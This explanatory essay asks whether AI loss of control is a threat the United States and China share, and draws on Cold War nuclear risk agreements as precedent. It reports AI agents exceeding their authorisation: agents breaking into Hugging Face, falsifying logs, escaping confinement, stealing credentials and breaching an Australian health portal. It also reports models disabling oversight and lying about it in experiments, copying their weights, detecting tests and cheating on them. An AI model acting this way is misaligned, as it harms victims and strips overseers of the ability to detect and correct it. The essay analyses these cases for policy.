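# Loss of Control of AI as a Threat Shared by the United States and China

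## The argument and the people it is addressed to

Loss of control of AI occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Some researchers and former officials make a shared-threat argument: such an event would endanger every state, whoever built the system, so rival states have reason to cooperate against it. They direct this argument above all at the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, and often compare the danger to accidental nuclear war, which Washington and Moscow both worked to prevent while they aimed missiles at each other.

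The two governments held official talks on AI risk in 2024, let them lapse, and resumed them in 2026. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping, China's president, as saying in Washington that September that the development of AI should always remain "under human control". Wanting to keep AI under control is equally consistent with planning to build the most powerful AI first, so neither the talks nor the remark shows that either government accepts the shared-threat argument.

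### Loss of control, misalignment and misuse

In July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, and the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting summarised by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The falsified logs matter more here than the break-in, because operators cannot readily stop activity that is hidden from them. The incident is a small example of loss of control, while the shared-threat argument concerns a much graver case, in which a more capable system does lasting damage before anyone regains control of it, or nobody regains control at all.

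Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company asks a system to reduce customer complaints, and the system does so by making the complaint form hard to find. If a manager notices and corrects this, the misalignment has caused some trouble, but the company has not lost control of the system. Misalignment is therefore distinct from loss of control, though it is one possible cause of it.

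Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told VOA that the two governments would probably want to discuss incidents such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a criminal gang ordered the same attack, patients would suffer just as much, but it would be misuse because the system did what its operators wanted. A government can fight misuse by restricting access to powerful systems and pursuing the people who abuse them. Neither measure does much about a system that escapes the control of its own developers, who had every right to run it.

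### The four premises

The shared-threat argument rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI could escape human control.
2. The harm would reach every state, whoever built the system.
3. Rival governments can come to see this.
4. Seeing it gives them sufficient reason to cooperate while they compete.

Premise 1 supports the conclusion that AI would be dangerous even if no government, company or criminal meant harm. Someone who rejects the premise can still favour talks about AI, but those talks would be about misuse, military accidents or trade.

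Premise 1 alone gives each government a reason to be careful at home, but no reason to care what happens in its rival's laboratories. If an escaped system hurt only the country that built it, Washington could treat a Chinese accident as China's problem, or even as a stroke of luck. Under premise 2, the harm would not be confined to that country. The two premises together therefore give the governments a common interest, since each side is safer if the other's developers are careful too.

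States do not act on interests they fail to recognise, so the argument needs premise 3. That premise makes persuasion worth attempting, and scientists and former officials who travel to explain the danger are relying on it.

Premise 4 connects a recognised danger to cooperation. A government could accept the earlier premises and still decide that the safest course is to reach the most advanced AI before its rival and supervise it alone. It could also expect the rival to cheat on any agreement. Some of the analysts who spoke to ABC News agreed that out-of-control AI was, in theory, a threat to both powers, though they differed on how likely a catastrophe was and thought substantial cooperation unlikely any time soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, explained that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition.

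### One short statement of the case

In August 2026, Thomas Greminger, the executive director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), made the argument to general readers in the GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). The article first appeared on the website of the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. It is short and clear, and it shows how much the argument usually takes for granted.

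Greminger rests premise 1 on authority. He writes that scientists warn people may lose control of autonomous AI systems altogether, and he cites the May 2023 statement in which scientists and public figures listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That is reasonable in a newspaper, but it gives a sceptical official neither a mechanism nor a probability. He offers even less for premise 2. He writes, "No responsible country wants to unleash catastrophic risk", which is a claim about what states want and doesn't establish how far the damage would spread.

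The problem is greater for premise 3. Greminger cites two signs that the powers may be converging: Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to prevent AI risks, and an apparent interest on both sides in guardrails, "particularly to keep the most powerful models away from malign actors". But keeping models away from malign actors guards against misuse rather than loss of control. *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, in The Straits Times, reports that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point in May, when he told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". A government can sincerely say all this without believing that an AI system might escape its makers' control. Evidence that both governments worry about AI therefore supports the shared-threat argument less than it appears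 to, at least until it is clear which danger they have in mind.

On premise 4, Greminger claims only that a shared perception of threat "may be sufficient to bring even strategic rivals to the ...". He is probably right, since governments that distrust each other often meet, and a meeting commits them to very little. But he ultimately wants a "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk", an idea he takes from a Strategic Foresight Group report, under which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and collective responses. Rivals would have to accept limits on a technology that, as Greminger himself notes, great powers want to exploit for their own advantage. He quotes Donald Trump's remark about AI that whoever wins the race "is probably going to win, period". Greminger's precedents, which include the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation,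 show that states with opposed world views can cooperate against a common danger. However, no state expected to gain a decisive lead over its rivals by thinning the ozone layer, whereas Trump's remark implies that AI could provide one.

### Official and unofficial tracks

People can put this argument to governments in several settings, which diplomats call tracks. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, defines the tracks by who takes part.

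Track I is diplomacy between governments, such as the meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The US delegation came from the White House and the Departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation included officials from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office (White House, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*, 2024).

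Track 1.5 dialogues bring together private experts and officials acting in an unofficial capacity. For example, the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2013) took a delegation to Beijing for talks on avoiding crises in East Asia. The delegation included a former national security advisor, a former head of the US Navy, a scholar of Asia, and serving Pentagon and State Department officials. NTI describes a similar dialogue on nuclear weapons that brought Americans and Chinese together from 2004 until 2019.

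Track II dialogues involve only private experts, such as academics, retired officials and scientists. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, are one example. In practice, according to the book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, participants in processes called Track Two range from complete outsiders to officials "acting in their private capacity". Under the stricter definition, some of those meetings would be Track 1.5.

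There are good reasons to try an argument in the unofficial tracks first. In a USIP article, practitioner Jennifer Staats says that officials in Track 1.5 can go beyond their government's talking points without fearing that their comments will become public. They can also float "trial balloon" ideas and improve them before anything enters official policy. If official talks break down, the unofficial channel may continue.

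There is a further reason to make the shared-threat argument through Track II dialogue. A Princeton University study adopts the definition of Track II by Joseph Montville, who describes it as a way to explore solutions without formal negotiation or "bargaining for advantage". An official who proposes limits on AI is negotiating, and the other side will look for a catch. Jake Sullivan, national security advisor to President Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese "naturally view" any American initiative to restrict a capability "as being a trap". A scientist with no export controls to defend may get a more patient hearing for the same point, and premise 3 depends on such a hearing.

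Unofficial talks, however, are not binding. USIP's practitioners say they work best when participants share what they have learned with their governments, such as through confidential briefings and memos. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began in Track II and finished in Track I. According to the Princeton study, Track II is less promising when the parties see no interest in negotiating and outside powers want the conflict to continue. Only the first condition readily applies to AI, but it is a serious concern because successful Track II work often depends on the interest in negotiating that the argument's advocates are trying to create.

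The main official contacts on AI between the two governments are these:

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi affirm the need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023).
- 14 May 2024, Geneva: delegations from both governments discuss AI risk and safety, according to the White House.
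- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: on a visit dated in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), Trump and Xi agree to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).
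- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: the two sides agree to establish an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agree that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, by Bessent's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that after Shenzhen, Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI without saying what they would contain. His administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, so an American official who speaks of superintelligence in these talks does not necessarily mean a machine more intelligent than people.

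### Why diplomats and security officials are a distinct audience

A computer scientist may find premise 1 the interesting part of the argument. But an official who handles China policy in Washington, or America policy in Beijing, mostly asks what another government can do, what it intends, and how anyone would find out if it cheated. Loss of control fits those questions badly because no hostile government is behind the threat.

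An AI agent run by an American company could get into the control system of a Chinese power grid without anyone in Washington ordering it, and perhaps before the company knew. Officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from American servers and have good reason to look for the person who ordered it. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who wrote about the planned incident channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Deterrence is also of limited help, because a threat of retaliation cannot dissuade a government from an attack it never decided to make, though it might push that government to supervise its companies more closely.

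In verification, too, an honest declaration provides less assurance about loss of control than it would about arms. An arms inspector who counts missiles is checking whether the other side has told the truth. With loss of control, the other side may be honest and still be wrong, because its developers have misjudged their own system. Even the more familiar problem of checking compliance is unsolved. After Shenzhen, neither government explained how anyone would monitor the understanding on military AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

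Officials tend to treat an unfamiliar danger as one they know how to handle. Bessent's worry in May about non-state actors is one example. By November he was describing the new dialogue partly as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", in a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This aim is sensible, but it concerns what the governments might do to each other after an accident more than the accident itself.

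Another familiar response is suspicion of the rival. Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan said that Beijing expected less from artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) and so found talk of misalignment and loss of control "a bit abstract". This is an American reading of Chinese motives. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was also in Geneva, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in such AI as it claims. There was resistance on the American side too. Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper in May 2026 that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing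 AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

In comments to VOA, Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at Brookings, distinguished accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Officials can use this distinction, but in the first hours of an incident the two may look the same from outside, and an official would have to act before knowing which it was. Even an official who accepts that an accident can happen without anyone intending it will want to know whom it would hurt.

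## Whether loss of control would threaten every state alike

Who would be hurt by a loss of control depends on how badly control fails, and researchers use the term for failures of very different sizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, uses it only for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Both definitions exclude small failures that people fix within days, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which was a loss of control only in a broader sense.

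*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear and actionable definition of loss of control in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. This could cause trouble in diplomacy, because two governments could agree that they oppose loss of control while one is thinking of a misbehaving AI agent and the other of the end of human authority. Here, "severe loss of control" means the kind that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse.

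### The evidence for premise 1

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a severe loss of control would require three things. An AI system would need the capabilities to undermine control, such as the ability to evade oversight, carry out long plans and defeat attempts to stop it. It would also need a tendency to use those capabilities to undermine control, either because someone told it to or because it was misaligned. And people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity. For example, an agent that can rent cloud computers has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot doesn't.

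Laboratory experiments have produced rudimentary versions of some of these capabilities. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's behaviour). But the settings were artificial, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The assessment concluded in February 2026 that current systems "do not pose immediate loss of control risks", partly because agents still lost track of long tasks.

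Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome of losing control of AI. Others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They disagree because they have different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The dispute is largely about models that nobody has built, so an official can't resolve it by finding out which experts know more about today's models.

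Better testing would help, but it has limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which sets out the views of a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, describes the assessment of loss-of-control risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Researchers can measure whether a model resists shutdown or copies itself in a given experiment. These results are evidence about single components of the danger, and they do not show that a current system could combine them and escape control permanently.

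The tests are also becoming less reliable, because some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that its evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 could not provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment, because its outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Casper and Mindermann add that the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. A good test result is therefore less reassuring than it appears, though a sceptical official could fairly point out that this doesn't show the model is dangerous.

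### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI agents acted outside their authorisation on real computer systems. The best documented case is the Hugging Face break-in in July, which OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Adevărul's *Sute de agenți AI au scăpat de sub control*, which relays reporting by Politico, they found that the attack lasted seven days and that the agents behind it belonged to a larger group of about 1,200. The agents in this group were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

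The main victim was Hugging Face, an American company. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the models it offers to the public. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken out until Hugging Face alerted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*.

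OpenAI was also a victim. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face published its disclosure, agents escaped the computer meant to confine them and reached other OpenAI systems. In a separate incident that day, agents stole OpenAI credentials and tampered with the company's cloud environment. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

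The Australian case happened earlier but came to light later. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. The agent lacked the safeguards usual in public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review, had documented it internally by 12 August, and notified the responsible Australian agency on 10 September. The government's own systems had never detected the intrusion, and prime minister Anthony Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

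The harm in Australia was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes deputy prime minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

These cases give officials evidence that an AI agent can attack an outside organisation without human instructions. They also show that control can fail in several places at once. The agents acted without being asked, OpenAI did not notice in time, and the victim in Australia did not notice at all. METR and Redwood also found that one in five of the agents they examined had expressed a clear interest in manipulating evidence.

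The cases do not show that a catastrophe is likely. Hugging Face removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the compromised credentials, which was inconvenient but far from extremely costly. There is no public sign that OpenAI was unable to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. A sceptic can also argue that the failures were avoidable. Casper and Mindermann themselves write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This supports the view that good monitoring will keep such systems in check only if developers use those methods, and in these cases they did not use them well enough.

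The Hugging Face case weakens one source of reassurance. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited agents' inability to sustain long tasks as a barrier to severe loss of control. In July, the activity lasted a week because many agents shared information, so no single agent had to keep going that long. According to Adevărul, some of them ran experiments that risked failure at their own task to produce information useful to the group. Agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking. Jeffrey Ladish, whose organisation Palisade Research studies AI agents, told Reuters that this made the behaviour more worrying than cheating in one subject alone. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for limited failures and has become more plausible for severe ones, though for those it remains a forecast.

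### Three meanings of "shared"

Advocates of the shared-threat argument often run three claims together:

- The harm crosses borders, so people outside the country where the system was built suffer too.
- The harm does not depend on who built the system, so a state is in as much danger from its own developers' system as from its rival's.
- The harm falls equally on all, so every state loses about as much as every other.

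In their introduction, Casper and Mindermann first say that a malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere in the world. They then make the much stronger claim that no organisation or country benefits from AI incidents, because the harm would "damage everyone collectively". The second claim does not follow from the first, because harm that can cross borders may not reach every country. A factory that spills chemicals into a river may poison people in the next country, but only those who live downstream. Similarly, one country's AI accident may leave its rival unharmed or even better off.

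Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a testing environment designed by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to researchers at the American firm Frontier Security. The Straits Times reports in *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* that, unlike some of the American models that escaped their tests, it did not go on to attack outside organisations. The escape is evidence that the builder's nationality matters little, because it suggests that Chinese developers also have trouble confining their systems, but it is not an example of a Chinese system harming anyone abroad.

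### Four test cases

Four cases, in rising order of severity, show how much of the phrase "every state alike" survives in each.

| Case | Does the harm cross borders? | Is the danger the same whoever built the system? | Does it fall equally on all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contained accident in one laboratory | No | No, the builder suffers | No |
| An agent that damages a third country | Yes | Largely, for the victim | No |
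| A runaway system that looks like a deliberate attack | Yes | No, the builder's government gets the blame | No, though both rivals are in danger |
| A system that no state can stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it leaves no government able to protect its people |

**A contained accident.** If the only incidents in July had been the two inside OpenAI's own systems, the company would have lost time and money, but no other country would have suffered directly. A Chinese competitor might have benefited from the delay. Chinese developers could still have learned from the accident, because their own systems might fail in the same way. But that makes the danger similar in both countries rather than shared, since a contained accident in one does not directly harm the other.

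Casper and Mindermann argue that a local accident could harm other countries indirectly, because a few high-profile incidents anywhere can cause enough unease to prevent everyone from enjoying a technology's benefits. That could well happen with AI, but it would not necessarily hurt every state equally. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese diplomats have argued that the United States, rather than China, is driving the most dangerous advances in AI. An accident at an American company would make that argument more persuasive.

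The Medicare breach is a mild example of damage to a third country. The files would have been just as exposed if the agent had come from a Chinese company, but Australia's response would probably have been very different. Albanese's government complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, Australian officials might well have suspected espionage.

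The harm was also very unequal. The agent got into what Information Age describes as a dated legacy system, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected government platform. A more serious accident would probably also do the most damage in countries with old systems and few people to defend them. Neither the United States nor China lost any data in the Medicare breach. Third countries have good reason to want both powers to be careful, but the two powers do not necessarily share the danger those countries face. Unequal harm can also weaken the incentive to cooperate.

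**A runaway system that looks like an attack.** In this case, an AI system does serious damage in a rival country, whose government cannot tell whether anyone ordered it. The Hugging Face break-in shows how long such uncertainty can last. When the company disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement. It wrote of an "attacker" and did not know whether the model behind the agents was openly available or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the break-in to an unidentified attacker. OpenAI first said publicly on 21 July that its own unreleased models were responsible, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

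That was a favourable case, since the victim and the developer were both American companies and the developer came forward. Between rival governments, a denial would be almost useless, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would deny it too. If the June breach had hit a Chinese ministry rather than an Australian portal, Beijing might have asked Washington about it in early July. Had American officials then asked OpenAI, the company might well have replied, sincerely, that it knew of no such breach.

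The technical record might not settle the matter either, since agents can falsify it, as they did in the Hugging Face case. Early official accounts can also be incomplete. In September, Marles described the agent's contact with other Australian websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, as "entirely normal". Documents that reached parliament in November show that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute.

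A government could also carry out a deliberate attack and claim that an AI agent had acted on its own. This excuse will become more believable as real accidents become more common. Victims would encourage more attacks if they always accepted it, but by always rejecting it they may punish a government for something it did not do.

In this third case, who built the AI matters a great deal, because that determines whom the victim blames. The harm is also unequal. The victim suffers the original damage, the builder's country may suffer the victim's response, and states outside the conflict may suffer nothing unless the conflict spreads.

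If no state could stop an AI system, it would not matter which country had built it, because that country's government would be as powerless as any other. The Los Angeles Times observes that building a superintelligent system, one that is fully autonomous and can outperform people at every task, could mean "ceding sovereignty, rather than entrenching it" for both the United States and China. If the result were human extinction, or a world in which people no longer had any say over their future, no country would be far enough away to escape it, and none would benefit from a rival being worse off.

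Even so, an AI system that cannot be stopped would not necessarily threaten every state equally. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) states that an irreversible loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, but that the results would probably be bad and last indefinitely.

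Casper and Mindermann report that scientists fear some AI agents could soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace, and agents have already earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. If such agents spread widely and survived by fraud, they might be impossible to eradicate, but a rich state with good defences would suffer less than a poor one. Loss of control would therefore threaten every state equally only if the system were both unstoppable and powerful enough to take away every government's ability to protect its people.

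A total and irreversible loss of control, which would endanger all states alike, is also the case with the least evidence. The Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence for that shared danger because it was small and reversible, and its effects were unequal. The claim may still deserve attention, because a government can reasonably prepare for a disaster that is unlikely but irreversible. But its advocates have to argue directly for the probability of that disaster, because the incidents of 2026 don't establish it.

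### The reply from mistaken retaliation

Advocates can reply that the lesser cases are dangerous enough for rivals. An AI accident could draw the United States and China into a conflict even if it did not harm them equally. VOA describes the risk that an autonomous system could create "a crisis neither side intended". If one government mistook an accidental intrusion into its power grid for an attack and retaliated, the other, which had not ordered the intrusion, would see the retaliation as an unprovoked attack and might respond.

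The danger would be greatest if an AI agent disrupted the systems a government uses to command its nuclear forces. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of such an incident should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. They would have very little time to find out what had happened, and a mistake could be irreversible even if the AI system that caused it was easy to switch off.

This is a better argument for the two powers than the claim that every accident harms everyone. It requires only that an agent somewhat like those of 2026 gets into a much more sensitive place at a bad moment, and does not depend on superintelligence or an AI system that nobody can stop.

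Still, each step could fail. Governments regularly discover foreign intrusions in their networks and rarely respond with force. The victims in 2026 investigated and complained, but they were an American company and an American ally, so their restraint is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to an American agent in its power grid, or Washington to a Chinese one.

The reply also supports a narrower conclusion than the one advocates began with. This conclusion applies to rivals able and inclined to retaliate, and to any countries their conflict would draw in, rather than to every state. The harm the two powers would share is a conflict that began by mistake, triggered by the AI system. A government could take that danger seriously and want better ways to warn its rival and to tell accidents from attacks, while accepting no limit on how powerful its own AI becomes.

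## Accidental nuclear war as the Cold War precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union found ways to warn each other about nuclear accidents long before they agreed to cut their arsenals. Between 1963 and 1987 they made a series of agreements to prevent a war neither side had chosen, while each kept thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. Advocates of the shared-threat argument cite this record to support premise 4, that recognising the danger is reason enough for rivals to cooperate. Greminger, for example, opens an article for the GCSP by observing that rival powers have contained nuclear threats before.

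### From the Cuban missile crisis to the hotline

Both governments worried about accidental war for years before they agreed on even an inexpensive safeguard against it. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts met in Geneva in 1958 without conclusive results, according to the official account printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). In 1962 each government included better communications between leaders in a larger disarmament plan, but Moscow would not separate the idea from the rest of its plan.

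During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a confrontation over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, messages between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sometimes took many hours to arrive (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*). At one point Kennedy's advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess Moscow's intentions. After the crisis, Washington proposed a direct line in December. Moscow accepted in April 1963, to the surprise of American officials, and the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June.

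The hotline was a teleprinter link, not a telephone. A cable ran from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Each wrote in its own language, so the two sides exchanged teleprinters and a year's supply of spare parts.

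The first real message on the hotline told Moscow that Kennedy had been assassinated, according to an operator quoted in eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, the two sides exchanged about twenty messages, and Washington used the line to prevent misunderstandings about its fleet in the Mediterranean. But the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at that point. Simon and Simon, in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, also find it a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis. Later presidents sent threats over the hotline too. Jimmy Carter claimed that he used it for the toughest message of his presidency,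 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

### The agreements that followed

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where both delegations turned out to be worried about accidental war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) required each side to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each side also had to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and about unidentified objects on its warning systems, if these could create a risk of war. Each had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its territory in the other's direction.

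A protocol of 1976 made these warnings faster. The text, attached to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977), lists six situations and gives each a short message made up of a code word and a number. They are:

- a possible nuclear detonation
- unidentified objects on a warning system
- interference with a warning system
- an unarmed missile that has strayed
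- an unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender needs the other side to clarify its actions
- an unexplained nuclear incident in which the sender fears that the other side will misread its own actions

Each government already had the full text of every message, so the sender only had to transmit a word and a number. The protocol apparently stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Presidents mostly kept their use of the hotline secret too, so it is hard to know whether anyone ever sent one of these codes.

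The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea because their warships and aircraft had spent years harassing each other, and ships had sometimes collided. The two governments agreed to keep their ships at a safe distance, to stop simulating attacks on each other and to review compliance every year.

Their navies used this agreement constantly, even when relations were terrible. In April 1980, a few months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). American officers protested to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington. An American diplomat who attended one of the annual reviews in the mid-1980s recalled to the U.S. Naval Institute that a Soviet admiral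 there admitted one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him. The meetings stayed out of the press, which probably made such admissions easier. The agreement didn't end the incidents, though. *Incidents at Sea*, Bogart's review of a history of the subject, reports more than 300 since 1972 between the U.S. Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies.

In November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials had, to varying degrees, feared a Western first strike in 1983. The declaration required neither side to do anything, so governments could only repeat it, as the United States, China and three other nuclear powers did in January 2022. But in Geneva the two leaders also asked experts to study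 the idea of centres for reducing nuclear risk.

That idea had come from a group led by two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (2023), the group wanted the two sides to exchange information about actions that the other might misinterpret, stay in contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism and voluntarily discuss their nuclear doctrines. The centres that the governments agreed to in 1987 did more routine work. They passed on notices of missile launches and, later, the inspection notices that arms treaties required. This gave them regular practice in communicating, which a line reserved for emergencies would not have provided.

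### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, falsely showed a Soviet attack (1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive). Software that simulated an attack for a test had got into the live warning display, and the system automatically passed the warning on to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

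Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a report to Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, a memorandum by a White House military aide. Within about a minute, officers noticed that the display didn't match the sensors. It showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but neither the radars nor the launch-detection satellites, which were working normally, detected any. An emergency conference judged the attack false in less than six minutes.

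By then, ten fighters had taken off in response to the warning, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert.

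Four days later the Soviet ambassador delivered a message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Vance (1979), the secretary of state's evening report to Carter, includes the text. Brezhnev wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that such errors must be excluded completely, "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He was especially disturbed by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown about the alarm at the time.

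The Soviet leader, alarmed by the incident, referred only to "reports", which suggests that Washington had not warned him. The 1971 agreement, by then eight years old, may not have required a warning. It covered unidentified objects that warning systems had detected, and in this case there were no objects, only a display that officers quickly dismissed.

Officials in Washington disagreed about what Brezhnev wanted. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the message as "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign". His suspicion had some basis, because NATO was about to decide whether to place new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and doubts about America's control of its weapons would help opponents of the plan. The U.S. Department of State's *TNF* (1979), a telegram on how to brief the allies, expressed the same worry. Marshall Shulman, an adviser on Soviet policy,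 asked in a memo released by the U.S. Department of State (1979) whether Americans wouldn't be concerned about a similar Soviet false alert. He lost the argument, and the reply called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable". Moscow answered that its concern had been "profound and natural".

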